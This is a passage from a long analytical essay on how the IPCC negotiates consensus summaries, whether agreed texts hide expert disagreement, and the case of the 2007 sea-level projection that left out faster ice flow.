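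In its disclaimer about the same report, the United States cited the IPCC's definitions of acceptance and approval to argue that neither amounts to endorsing the findings. That reading was politically convenient but defensible. The disclaimer is also a government's own statement that joining a procedural consensus does not mean believing the findings.

More often, delegates get past a disagreement with a footnote that explains a term without saying which governments or experts took which side. Skea's slides list several from the 2022 reports under the heading "Beam me out of here". One explains what "unabated" fossil fuels are, giving the capture of at least 90% of a power plant's carbon dioxide as an example of abatement. Another says the term "nature-based solutions" is under debate because some worry it suggests that nature alone can solve climate change.

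Countries can also rely less on the minutes to record their views. By the end of the Bangkok session in March 2026, the Panel had failed to approve the minutes of its three previous sessions. Several European countries and Panama wanted the minutes to name the countries that spoke and say how many took each side. Saudi Arabia opposed this. France asked for the minutes to include everything delegates had said, which Saudi Arabia called "unacceptable". Because the Panel approves its minutes by consensus, a dispute over how to record disagreement can delay their approval.

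### The case for speaking with one voice

Governments created the IPCC partly to give rival states a common account of the science. The UN General Assembly resolution of 1988 asked for "internationally coordinated scientific assessments", as Carbon Brief notes. An expert group, the seven-member Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, had already been set up in 1986 and had the support of two UN bodies and the International Council of Scientific Unions. It is now largely forgotten, though this doesn't prove that a panel of governments was necessary, since the two bodies differed in size and in much else.

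Supporters of the IPCC's model argue that governments are more likely to trust an assessment they took part in. Carr and Rubenstein, in *Challenges to Authority*, cite the historian Amy Dahan-Dalmedico, who wrote that countries were "hardly likely to accept analysis" from a process that had excluded them. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, credit line-by-line approval with securing political support from all participating governments. They also list its drawbacks, including slower work and political negotiation over scientific summaries.

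This argument supports including governments, but it doesn't show that they must all accept the same text, because a government could take part fully and still record its dissent. The case for a single text also depends on the claim that official dissent would do more harm than good.

The usual argument against minority reports is that they could be quoted selectively. Carr and Rubenstein describe how opponents of regulation treated any remaining uncertainty as a reason to wait. Their example is a coalition for "sound science" that a public relations firm working for the tobacco company Philip Morris set up in the 1990s. Such campaigners could have quoted a minority report as an official IPCC document, however few people had signed it. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, also wanted to bring some order to what he saw as "chaos" in the public understanding of climate science.

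But an institution that rests its authority on unanimity is easy to attack. Hulme points out that some defenders and many critics of the IPCC assume that science done properly ends in agreement. If that were so, one credible dissenter would be enough to discredit the whole. Politicians add to the risk when they overstate what the consensus covers. In 2009 Kevin Rudd, then Australia's prime minister, described the IPCC's findings as "the conclusion of 4,000 scientists". The IPCC had encouraged this kind of counting by listing more than 2,500 expert reviewers alongside its authors in its publicity. Reviewing a draft does not imply endorsing it, and a reviewer may have objected to much of it.

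Hulme also compares scientific assessments to courts and parliaments, whose decisions carry authority without unanimity. The comparison shows that published dissent needn't destroy an institution's standing, but its relevance to the IPCC is limited because a court's ruling binds people whether or not they find it convincing, while the IPCC can't compel anyone. Whether the IPCC would gain or lose from minority reports depends on how its readers would react. Some would take them as a sign of honesty, and others as permission to ignore the main text.

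The remaining argument is that treaty talks need a shared starting point. Governments agreed the UN climate convention in 1992, two years after the first assessment, and the fifth assessment is credited with informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goal. Hulme cites 1998 research in which Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues concluded that the IPCC's long-standing range for equilibrium climate sensitivity, 1.5°C to 4.5°C, had "anchored" the policy debate. Negotiators who accept the same range can focus on who should cut emissions and by how much.

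This history fits the argument but can't prove it, since nobody knows how the talks would have gone if the report had included dissent. Agreement on a text also doesn't guarantee that governments will support it later. At the 2018 climate summit, four countries refused to let the summit welcome the report on 1.5°C, so its decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" instead.

### How other assessments have ended

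The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD), which reviewed how research could reduce hunger and poverty, handled failed agreement differently. In 2008, 58 governments approved its summaries. Australia, Canada and the United States did not fully approve the main summary, and the assessment published their reservations with it. This kept the dissent visible and meant the text did not have to satisfy every government. But it also gave three major agricultural exporters an official statement to cite whenever anyone quoted the findings at them.

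Negotiations over the seventh Global Environment Outlook, a broad assessment from the UN Environment Programme, went worse in 2025. Governments reportedly could not agree on a summary at all, and the programme published the scientists' report without a negotiated one. The findings therefore lacked the shared endorsement that is supposed to justify the negotiation.

The IPCC has so far avoided both outcomes, though partly by deleting material, as it did in Berlin. Unlike IAASTD, it gets every participating government to back one text, but readers may not find out what that text omits. The failure in 2025 shows the risk of telling scientists to refuse all compromises. If the rules require a negotiated summary and enough governments hold out, there may be no summary.

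A narrower task can also make agreement easier. Velasco and colleagues describe the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, which dates from 1955 and has only 31 member countries. It assesses radiation and its risks but leaves safety standards and economic questions to other bodies. The IPCC is open to all the world's governments and also assesses ways to cut emissions, the subject of many of its hardest disputes.

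### When a member leaves

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC. The order also covers the UN climate convention, but not the UN itself or the World Meteorological Organization. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) contains the full order, and the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) also lists the IPCC among the affected bodies.

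Because of that omission, the United States still qualifies as a member on a plain reading of the rules. Under IPCC procedures, a country needs only to belong to one of those two bodies, and the *Principles* contain no clause about leaving. In practice, withdrawal means that the United States stops sending delegates and money.

An absent government can't maintain an objection, so its exit makes procedural consensus easier to reach on text it would have opposed. It also removes support for text it would have defended. American delegates have done both. They defended text in 2007, when they complained that others were weakening the sentence on nuclear power, and in 2023, when they urged the session to accept the authors' wording on a headline statement. Summaries therefore won't necessarily become stronger without them.

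The more certain effect of a US absence would be on what the agreement means. When the United States recorded its reservations in 2018, it was still a party to the approved text, and other governments could hold it to that. If it takes no part in the next approval session, it will not have agreed to any of the summary. A consensus among the remaining governments would be just as valid under the rules, but it would no longer include the world's largest economy. If other reluctant governments also left instead of objecting, the IPCC could reach agreement more quickly, but fewer of the countries whose cooperation matters would be committed to the result.

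American scientists can still take part in writing the chapters. The *Principles* let the IPCC invite experts "in their own right", and observer organisations can nominate authors without going through a government. So the consensus among authors may still include Americans after the consensus among governments no longer does. But they will have less official help. In February 2025, US authorities had already blocked ten staff who supported the mitigation group from doing IPCC work, and the group's American co-chair, Kate Calvin, missed the session in Hangzhou, according to press accounts collected in Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*.

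The IPCC also loses US funding, which Carbon Brief calculated at about 30% of all voluntary contributions since 1988, or more than 53 million Swiss francs. Other countries made up the shortfall during Trump's first term, and Sweden has now promised to raise its contribution by 150%. The IPCC's trust fund helps pay for experts from developing countries to attend meetings, so a lasting shortfall could also narrow the range of people whose agreement the IPCC seeks.

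## How an agreed text can hide disagreement

A panel can agree on a text that few of its members would have written on their own. Some philosophers and climate scientists argue that such a text misleads readers about how far the experts differ. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts differ on a question.
2. Their group has to issue a single text.
3. Members sign a text that they can tolerate, even if it doesn't match what they think.
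4. Readers take the text for what each member believes.
5. Readers therefore misjudge how much the experts' views vary.

All four premises have to hold for the same question, and some are better supported than others. The conclusion concerns only the spread of opinion, so a text could hide disagreement and still give a good central estimate. It also doesn't imply that estimates are too low, because a panel can leave out its optimists as well as its pessimists.

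### What members sign

Experts differ on some climate questions and hardly at all on others. Hulme contrasts research on whether humans are changing the climate, where agreement is strong, with research on how fast the Antarctic ice sheets could raise sea level. Critics who say that an agreed text hides disagreement therefore have to make that argument separately for each question. The argument is very weak for the finding that humans are warming the planet, because experts hardly disagree about it.

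The IPCC's single agreed text is partly a choice. IPCC rules let governments record differing views, but they seldom do, and many scientists like speaking with one voice. Hoppe and Rödder (2019), in *Speaking with one voice for climate science*, surveyed 138 climate researchers in northern Germany and found moderate support for speaking this way. Support was stronger in traditional climate sciences such as meteorology than in the social sciences, life sciences and geosciences.

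The idea that members sign what they can tolerate fits the IPCC's procedural consensus well. In *Consensus*, the philosopher of science Beatty points out that such a procedure does not show how far individual members agree. Signing such a text need not be dishonest. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert uses the term *joint acceptance* for cases where members let a position stand as their group's, whatever each privately believes.

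John Beatty's *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examines a group of geneticists whom the US National Academy of Sciences asked in the 1950s, before the IPCC existed, how much radiation people could safely receive. According to Dellsén, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, their 1956 report gave an agreed position on how many mutations different doses would probably cause. It left out how much the geneticists disagreed about how to calculate those numbers and how uncertain the results were. They appear to have omitted this deliberately, for fear of losing their authority.

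Beatty considers several motives for such silence, in passages quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*. One is paternalism, as when parents hide their differences from their children. Another is that experts who openly contest each other's knowledge may lead the public to doubt whether any of them is competent. Only a group with a good record could point to that record instead of hiding its disagreements. Naomi Oreskes, Michael Oppenheimer and Dale Jamieson, who studied several environmental assessments, write in Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* that many scientists have a more political worry, that officials will mistake differences of opinion for ignorance and use them as an excuse to do nothing.

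The radiation case shows that a respected panel can hide disagreement deliberately. It is weaker evidence about the IPCC, which has far more authors and eventually publishes its drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies. A team of IPCC authors is more likely to hide disagreement by settling on a sentence that nobody dislikes enough to oppose.

### An invented panel

The way a panel combines its experts' views can greatly affect the result, as an invented example shows. Half of the experts expect the sea at a certain port to rise by 0.5 m this century, and the other half expect 1.0 m. Each expert's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The lower group is more certain, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, compared with 0.3 m for the higher group.

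The port wants to know the chance of a rise of more than 1.0 m. The lower camp puts it at about one in 3.5 million, and the higher camp at 50%. The panel's answer depends on its rule for combining them:

| What the panel reports | Range | Chance of more than 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 0.36–1.38 m | 25% |
| Average of the quantiles | 0.42–1.08 m | 11% |
| Only what every expert accepts | 0.51–0.66 m | Near zero |

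Under the combined distribution, the range for each of the two averages has a 90% chance of containing the true rise. The range for "only what every expert accepts" is the overlap between the lower camp's 90% range (0.34–0.66 m) and the higher camp's 90% range (0.51–1.49 m).

To average probabilities, the panel picks a height, asks each expert for the chance that the rise will exceed it, and takes the mean. At 1.0 m, the mean of roughly 0% and 50% is 25%. The combined distribution is F(x) = ½F₁(x) + ½F₂(x), where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the two camps' probabilities that the rise will be x or less. This distribution has two humps, one for each camp.

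The panel averages quantiles by choosing a probability, asking each expert for the matching height (the *quantile*), and taking the mean of the heights. The lower camp sees a 5% chance of more than 0.66 m and the higher camp a 5% chance of more than 1.49 m, so the panel reports a 5% chance of more than 1.08 m. Repeating this for every probability p gives F⁻¹(p) = ½F₁⁻¹(p) + ½F₂⁻¹(p). If both distributions are normal, the result is also normal, and its mean and standard deviation are the averages of the original ones, here 0.75 m and 0.2 m. A rise of 1.0 m is 1.25 standard deviations above that mean, so the chance of a larger rise is 11%.

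Both averages have a mean of 0.75 m, but they make different assumptions about why predictions disagree. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a study of epidemic forecasts, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) explain that averaging probabilities treats each prediction as a possible future, so it keeps the differences between them. Averaging quantiles instead treats the predictions as noisy estimates of a single distribution, so the high and low ones should cancel out.

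Cooke (2022) proves in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the spread of the averaged quantiles doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If the higher camp expected 2.0 m instead of 1.0 m, the combined standard deviation would still be 0.2 m. With averaged probabilities, it would rise from 0.34 m to 0.78 m.

The evidence on which average is more accurate is mixed. Cooke tested both on 49 studies in which experts had also answered questions with known answers. At the usual 5% level, the test rejected the averaged quantiles as statistically inaccurate in 28 studies and the averaged probabilities in two. But *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* reports that averaged quantiles did better on professional forecasts of American growth and inflation. A plausible reason is that economic forecasters work from much the same data, so their differences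 are closer to noise.

The same issue arises with a defence of consensus that Hoppe and Rödder found in the literature, which holds that leaving out extreme opinions can be a strength, much as analysts drop outliers from a data set. That is reasonable if an expert with an extreme opinion has made a mistake, but not if that expert is one of the few who have allowed for a process the others ignore.

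Reporting only what every expert accepts differs from averaging their views. Everyone on the invented panel agrees that the chance of more than 1.0 m is at least one in 3.5 million, which most readers would take as zero. Oreskes, Oppenheimer and Jamieson give a simpler example in Scientific American, in which most scientists think an answer lies between 1 and 10, but some think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts 1 to 10 as possible, so the group reports that range.

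The experts in the invented panel also agree, though, that the chance is no more than 50%. They could unanimously say it is "somewhere between zero and 50%", which would reveal their disagreement. The rule hides the higher estimates only if the panel gives the lower limit and leaves out the upper one. Every expert finds the values in the overlapping range, 0.51–0.66 m, plausible, but none thinks the true rise will probably fall inside it. The lower camp gives that about a 40% chance, and the higher camp about 8%.

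IPCC authors normally settle on a range by discussion, not with a formula. A reader couldn't tell from the IPCC's calibrated language which of the two averages they had come closer to, since 25% and 11% both count as "unlikely". The higher camp's estimate would count as "about as likely as not".

### Shared uncertainty and disagreement

A single wide range can represent *shared uncertainty*, where experts are all unsure in much the same way, or disagreement between camps that are each fairly sure of a different answer.

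Suppose every expert on a second invented panel gives the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0.75 m and a standard deviation of 0.34 m. They put the chance of more than 1.0 m at 23%, close to the 25% that the divided panel gets by averaging its experts' probabilities. The divided panel's averaged distribution has the same mean and standard deviation, so the two panels might well publish the same sentence.

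The port would have good reason to treat the two cases differently. On the divided panel, the lower camp is almost certain that a sea wall built for a 0.75 m rise would be high enough, while the higher camp gives it a one-in-five chance. The port could ask why the camps differ, and it might be worth delaying the wall for research that would show which is right. On the panel with shared uncertainty, every expert gives the wall even odds, so the port has no rival views to compare.

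Readers also react differently to disagreement between experts than to uncertainty the experts share. Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, showed 130 students pairs of forecasts of sea-level rise in southern California over 50 years. Each pair spanned 10 to 40 inches. In one version, one expert predicted 10 inches and the other 40. In another, both experts gave a range of 10 to 40. In a mixed version, one expert predicted 10 to 25 inches and the other 25 to 40.

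The students preferred the experts who agreed on a wide range, and gave their lowest ratings to the pair who flatly contradicted each other. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* reviews several earlier studies that found a similar preference for vague agreement over precise conflict. The students' own estimates differed most from the experts' in the mixed version, where the students' ranges were too narrow.

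Professionals also distinguish between disagreement and shared uncertainty. Benjamin and Budescu describe an earlier experiment in which insurers received risk estimates from two modelling firms. The insurers tended to charge more for catastrophic risks such as floods when the firms disagreed, but more for house fires when both firms gave the same wide range. Merging the two estimates into one range would have hidden information that affected the price.

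### What readers take away

There is much less evidence that readers assume a summary describes what each member believes. Even IPCC authors may not be sure whose belief it describes. In *On the Value of "Consensus"* (2006), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. considered a sentence in the 2001 summary saying that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the recent warming. At the time, "likely" meant a chance of roughly two in three to nine in ten. Pielke asked whether anyone less certain than that was a sceptic, and anyone more certain an alarmist. In his experience, five IPCC contributors would give five different answers.

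Pielke also quotes a 2001 critique by Reilly and colleagues, who warned that readers could easily mistake the 2001 report's probabilities for a consensus among its many hundreds of contributors, although many of those listed "were never consulted about these probability judgments".

Pielke also cites work by Granger Morgan and colleagues, who asked experts separately how strongly aerosols, fine particles in the air, affect the climate. Several gave much wider ranges than the figure in the 2001 summary. Readers of that figure would have misjudged the spread of expert estimates, but mainly because individual experts were less sure than it suggested. This doesn't show that the experts were divided into camps.

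The public may also misunderstand consensus in other ways. In *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, Hawks reports that Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, thinks people take a scientific consensus for something like the result of an opinion poll. An opponent can then seem to discredit it by finding a few scientists who disagree. This supports the argument, though it is an editor's judgement and not a measurement.

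Surveys suggest that most people underestimate how much scientists agree that global warming is happening. *Scientists speaking with one voice* (Curry, 2015) summarizes a talk in which Hulme cited research showing that only about 35% of people believed most scientists think it is happening. The argument about hidden disagreement is therefore more convincing for officials who rely on a particular range than for the public's view of climate science as a whole.

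### Can a divided panel speak as one?

In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), Beatty and the political theorist Alfred Moore propose a different kind of consensus. They call a requirement of unanimity "pernicious" because it encourages members to say they agree when they don't, to protect the group's authority, and misleads the public about what scientists think. They say it also favours the status quo in any decision that depends on the outcome. Curry, a climate scientist critical of the IPCC's consensus-seeking, quotes the paper at length.

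Beatty and Moore propose *deliberative acceptance* instead. A panel may present a single position if it has tested that position against a serious alternative, if the minority feels heard and treated as an equal, and if even the minority agrees to let the position stand as the group's. The panel can then report openly that some members still disagree. Beatty and Moore expect this to raise confidence in the conclusion, because informed opponents have tested it. It would also undercut the argument about hidden disagreement, since readers would no longer assume that every member believes the text.

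One difficulty is that the minority's consent looks much like procedural consensus. A minority could still hold out for weaker wording, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it felt heard or just got tired, as delegates in Interlaken did. Someone also has to decide which minorities deserve a mention. IPCC lead authors already decide this when they judge whether a dissenting view is scientifically valid. So the main change would be disclosure, and its value depends on how readers react.

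Experiments so far give some reason for doubt. In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) asked 100 adults in the United States and Britain to imagine making choices, such as whether to buy a new medicine, with advice from two bloggers. Some participants read that both bloggers put the chance of a good outcome at 30% to 70%, while others read that one blogger put it at 30% and the other at 70%. Participants found the conflicting bloggers less credible. In a later experiment, conflict weakened participants' preferences less when the researchers offset this loss of credibility.

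This isn't a fair test of Beatty and Moore's proposal, because the bloggers hadn't discussed the question with each other and neither explained why the other might be wrong. A panel that sets out its internal debate might do better. Still, the result counts against assuming that readers will welcome visible dissent.

Dellsén argues that rational readers should welcome it, at least in one respect. Suppose experts agree on one claim but disagree on others in the same field. Their disagreement makes the agreed claim more trustworthy if this condition holds:

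P(they disagree on the others | they agree on the claim, and it is justified) > P(they disagree on the others | they agree on the claim, and it is not justified)

Dellsén thinks experts' agreement on one question is usually stronger evidence when they disagree on others. Experts who agree on an unjustified claim probably agree too easily, so they would tend to agree on other things too. If climate scientists argue openly about ice sheets, their agreement that humans are warming the planet should therefore count for more.

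That is a good reason to publish disagreements, but it supports trust only in the claims that experts agree on. It wouldn't help the port choose between 0.5 m and 1.0 m. It also describes how readers should reason, not how they actually reason, which is what Zhu and colleagues measured.

### What the chapters and confidence terms disclose

Defenders of the IPCC can reply that its reports already disclose disagreement. RealClimate (2004), a blog run by climate scientists, pointed out that an IPCC report contains the consensus but also covers more than that. Pielke criticized the emphasis on consensus but accepted that the full reports reflect almost the full range of views.

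Others are less sure what the reports capture. Hulme quotes a description of IPCC statements as a "lowest common denominator", from a 1997 work by the historian Paul Edwards and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider. Hulme also quotes a 2010 work by Edwards, according to which the IPCC captures "the full range of expert opinion". Guidance for the sixth assessment asked chapter teams to seek the full range of views but did not explain exactly what that meant or how to do it.

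Even when a chapter describes a dispute well, the summary has room for little more than a confidence rating. That rating depends partly on what the *Technical Summary* of the IPCC's 2013 physical science report calls the "degree of agreement", so a lower rating can warn readers of a dispute. But readers can't tell the reason for a rating from the rating alone. "Medium confidence" might mean that many good studies have conflicting results, or that only a few studies exist and they agree.

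Many users never see the summary. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) reviews how regional assessments and policy guidance have interpreted and simplified the IPCC's sea-level projections. Coastal planners often work from such guidance. If it included only the central figure from the invented panel, a planner would receive 0.75 m, which is neither camp's best estimate.

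## The 2007 sea-level estimate and what followed

Critics of the IPCC's search for consensus base much of their case on one sea-level projection. In 2007, the physical science summary of the Fourth Assessment projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 m by the 2090s. This range left out most of the additional rise that could occur if the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica began to flow faster into the sea, and later IPCC reports have given a much higher upper end. The 2007 range was clearly incomplete, but it is much harder to show that the search for agreement was the cause.

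### What the range included

*Summary for Policymakers* (Alley, Berntsen and colleagues, 2007) gave a separate range of sea-level rise for each of six emissions scenarios. The lowest, for a world that adopts clean technology, was 18 to 38 cm. The highest, for rapid growth powered by fossil fuels, was 26 to 59 cm. The often-quoted "18 to 59 cm" combines the bottom of the lowest range with the top of the highest.

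In the underlying chapter, the IPCC (2007) listed what went into each total. For the highest scenario, the parts were:

| Contribution | Rise by the 2090s |
|---|---|
| Expansion of warmer seawater | 0.17 to 0.41 m |
| Glaciers and small ice caps | 0.08 to 0.17 m |
| Greenland: melting minus snowfall | 0.02 to 0.12 m |
| Antarctica: melting minus snowfall | −0.14 to −0.03 m |
| Extra ice flow, held at its 1993–2003 rate | 0.00 to 0.07 m |
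| Total in the summary | 0.26 to 0.59 m |
| Left out: ice flow that speeds up with warming | −0.01 to 0.17 m |

The range for total sea-level rise is narrower than the sum of the ranges for its components because the components are unlikely to all reach their extremes together. The contribution from Antarctica's surface is negative because warmer air brings more snow, which stores water on land.

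Ice sheets also lose ice when their glaciers slide into the sea, and in the years before the report, satellites had shown many of these glaciers speeding up. When most of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke apart in early 2002, the glaciers behind it accelerated. Existing models could not reproduce this, and the IPCC wrote in its Technical Summary that models of the key processes "do not yet exist".

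The Fourth Assessment Report therefore assumed that the extra ice flow of 1993–2003 would continue unchanged for a century, which added about 3.5 cm. If the extra flow instead died away, the total fell by 2 cm. If it grew in proportion to global temperature, the top of the range rose by 10 to 20 cm. The report said that the likelihood of any of these three cases could not be judged.

The range covered the middle 90% of model results. The Fourth Assessment Report declined to estimate how likely the real rise was to fall inside it, citing records too short to test the models well and poorly known errors in its methods for land ice. But the same table gave "likely" ranges for temperature, so a hurried reader could easily have assumed that the sea-level figures meant something similar.

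### How the summary worded the warning

The heading of the sea-level column described the figures as a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". On the next page, the summary said that faster flow might add 0.1 to 0.2 m, that "larger values cannot be excluded", and that it could not give a best estimate or an upper bound. Three pages later, a sentence on the ice processes missing from the models said there was "no consensus on their magnitude".

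The review and approval process strengthened this warning. *Draft Summary for Policymakers* (Alley, Berntsen and colleagues, 2006), which governments received before the approval session in Paris, was more reassuring than the final text. It gave a central estimate for every scenario, such as 0.43 m for the highest, and described the projections as smaller than those of 2001. It put the effect of faster ice flow at 10 to 25% of the central estimate, or 4 to 11 cm in the highest scenario, and didn't mention larger values. The approved text dropped the central estimates, described the new midpoints as within 10% of the old ones, and added the sentence about larger values. Some of these changes may date from the written comments on the draft and not from the session itself.

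Two further attempts to improve the text failed. Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in the German delegation, described them on RealClimate (2007). Germany wanted to remove the constant ice-flow term from the table, which would have lowered the figures slightly but made it clear that they included no ice-flow changes at all. Nobody supported this, and the authors objected that they couldn't recalculate the numbers quickly. Germany also wanted the summary to mention that the models had underestimated past sea-level rise. For 1961–2003, they gave 1.2 mm a year, while measurements gave 1.8 mm. The approved summary reported that the known causes of the rise in those years added up to less than the measured total, but left out the chapter's inference that this "may imply an underestimate in projections".

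Many newspapers and blogs reported the new range as good news, because the top of the 2001 range had been 88 cm. Rahmstorf showed that the comparison was wrong. The 88 cm included 18 cm for uncertainty about land ice, and without it the top was 70 cm. Ending the projection in 2095, as the new report in effect did, lowered the top by another 5 cm. Using the new report's 90% range instead of the old 95% range lowered it by 3 cm more, to 62 cm, compared with 59 cm in the 2007 report. The scientists' expectations had hardly changed, but the 2007 report discussed the uncertainty about land ice in the text instead of including it in the range.

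Rahmstorf also pointed out that the sea-level figures, unlike the temperature figures, ignored the extra carbon dioxide that warming soils and oceans would release or fail to absorb. Including it might add roughly 15 cm to the top of the range. Because ice flow could add another 20 cm or more, and models had previously underestimated sea-level rise, he thought nobody could rule out a rise of more than a metre.

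### The critics' case

In September 2007, Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton University, and three colleagues took the argument further in *The Limits of Consensus*, a two-page article in *Science* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill et al., 2007). They argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that once a summary puts numbers on these outcomes, policymakers anchor on the numbers and neglect the extremes. The article accepted that consensus had been useful while governments still doubted the basic science, but argued that now that governments mostly accepted it, it was "equally important" for them to understand the possibilities that consensus might play down. Three of the four authors had worked on the Fourth Assessment.

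Sea level was their main example. In long extracts that Grist published, they complained that the summary's text recognised a larger contribution from the ice sheets, while its main numbers gave a narrower range with a lower top than in 2001. The summary also did not name the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 m.

The other examples came from across the report. Estimates of how warming affects the carbon cycle relied on models that left out carbon in thawing permafrost. Estimates of the cost of cutting emissions came mostly from models in which climate policy does not stimulate new technology. And the IPCC used a standard set of emissions scenarios as though they covered the full range of possible futures, though their designers never intended them to.

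The article also drew a parallel with the ozone layer. From 1974 onward, scientists projected ozone loss with models of chemical reactions between gases. Nearly all of these models left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, which most researchers had dismissed. Those reactions turned out to explain the Antarctic ozone hole, reported in 1985. Some researchers had worried about them earlier, but the assessments generally played the problem down.

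These examples show that experts who share a set of models can miss the same things, but not that anyone gave up a view to reach agreement. On West Antarctica, the critics' article said only that the omission "presumably" reflected a lack of consensus, which it attributed to the failure of the ice-sheet models.

"The Limits of Consensus" recommended that the IPCC supplement models with evidence from past climates, simple calculations based on observations, and expert elicitation, in which researchers ask experts for their own probability estimates. It also proposed more short special reports by small groups, "perhaps even by competing teams of experts", and suggested that full assessments might be needed only once a decade.

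Oppenheimer was blunter in an interview with Peck (2007) for *IEEE Spectrum*. He said that Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish writer who opposes costly climate policies, was touring the United States, citing the consensus figure and telling audiences that sea-level rise was no big deal. The IPCC had warned elsewhere in the report that the sea could rise much more, but Oppenheimer complained that it "doesn't say the two things at once". He expected opponents to exploit a franker account of uncertainty too, but thought the field was mature enough to withstand that.

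### The reply

Solomon, Alley and colleagues, five scientists who had led or written parts of the physical science report, replied in *Science* in January 2008 with a letter titled *A closer look at the IPCC report*. They wrote that the article contained "several misleading statements" and rejected the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led them to understate the risk of a large rise. They pointed to the warnings in the summary. According to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts common climate myths, they cited its open statement that scientists had reached no consensus on the size of the fast ice processes.

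In *Response*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) stood by the article. They wrote that the difference between a number in a prominent table and a qualification in the text was "critically important", because readers seize on numbers and often ignore the text around them. They said people were constantly quoting 59 cm as the maximum without qualification.

Both sides were largely right, because they were defending different claims. The working group's authors had disclosed the omission, even in the column heading, so the charge that they hid it was wrong. The critics were right about how people read the table, as press coverage had shown within weeks. Neither side established why the authors had presented the numbers as they did, because the critics offered no evidence from inside the writing team and the authors were vouching for their own motives.

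A better picture might have helped. GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, a chart from a Norwegian environmental communication centre, shows the 2007 range as a dark blue bar and extends it upward in light blue for the possible response of the ice sheets, so readers see both together. But the light blue bar has to end somewhere, and the IPCC had said it could not give an upper bound. Readers might have replaced one false maximum with a slightly higher one.

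### How West Antarctica lost its number

Jessica O'Reilly, an anthropologist, interviewed scientists who had studied the ice sheet and worked on the assessments. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) reports the results. Oppenheimer was helping to study a decision he had publicly criticised, so the findings that don't favour his side are especially interesting.

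In 2001, IPCC authors judged that the West Antarctic ice sheet would be stable until 2100, and gave a highly uncertain figure of up to 3 m of sea-level rise from it over a thousand years. Later observations undermined the judgement about this century, but no working model replaced the old ones. The 2007 report gave no projection for West Antarctica over either period, so policymakers had fewer numbers even though scientists had become more worried.

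Most of those interviewed agreed that the new data were the main reason. In passages quoted in Curry's *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), the study adds that the organisation of the work made things harder. The writing teams were new, and the IPCC had rearranged the chapters, putting evidence on ice flow in one, measurements of past sea level in another and projections in a third. In an earlier conference abstract, *Assessing Assessments*, O'Reilly (2009) also listed the methods for calculating uncertainty among the causes. Many people involved told O'Reilly that leaving the ice sheets out had been brave, while others called it a serious error.

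The interviewees "never mentioned pressure to come to a consensus". They may not have noticed such pressure or wanted to admit to it, but their accounts are the most direct evidence available about the deliberations, and count against the idea that a majority silenced colleagues who wanted a higher number. The study suggests that the authors may have been right not to force a consensus where none existed, but criticizes them for not publishing the competing numbers and saying openly that they disagreed.

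IPCC procedures did not rule out reporting a wide range, since other parts of the same assessment did roughly that. The working group on physical science showed a wide spread of results for climate sensitivity, with probabilities attached. The working group on impacts gave a range for the combined long-term contribution of the two ice sheets and rated its confidence in that range.

The same researchers with a fourth colleague, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, set out four options that the sea-level authors had in 2007:

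- use the existing ice-sheet models and explain their faults
- estimate the ice contribution by several simpler methods and show all the results
- present the calculated range as a probable lower bound
- calculate what they could, hold the extra ice flow constant, and describe the rest in words.

They chose the last option. Several authors later said in interviews that this was the best judgement possible at the time. That defence has some merit for the second option, because the simpler estimates were only just appearing in print. For example, *Sea level rise projections for current generation CGCMs* (Horton, Herweijer and colleagues, 2008), published a year after the Paris session, used the 2007 report's climate models with a formula linking temperature to sea level, and got a wider range with a higher top. The Fifth Assessment later gave such formulas low confidence because experts didn't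 agree on whether they were reliable.

The third option is harder to dismiss. It needed no new science, only a different label on the same numbers. That label would have been slightly inaccurate, since the extra ice flow might have died away. But that would have lowered the total by only 2 cm, while growing flow would have raised the top of the range by up to 20 cm.

### The later ranges

Ice-sheet models improved, and later reports brought more of the missing ice into the numbers. The highest emissions scenario in each report shows the change:

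| IPCC report | Projected rise | Meaning of the range | Rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Assessment, 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m by the 2090s | Spread of model results | Extra flow held constant |
| Fifth Assessment, 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m by 2100 | "Likely" | Included, except a collapse in Antarctica |
| Special report on the ocean and ice, 2019 | 0.61–1.10 m by 2100 | "Likely" | Larger Antarctic share |
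| Sixth Assessment, 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m by 2100 | "Likely" | Better-understood processes included, with a separate high-end storyline |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the reports used different scenarios and starting dates. But the increase was larger than it looks, because the top of a "likely" range is lower than the top of a 90% range would be.

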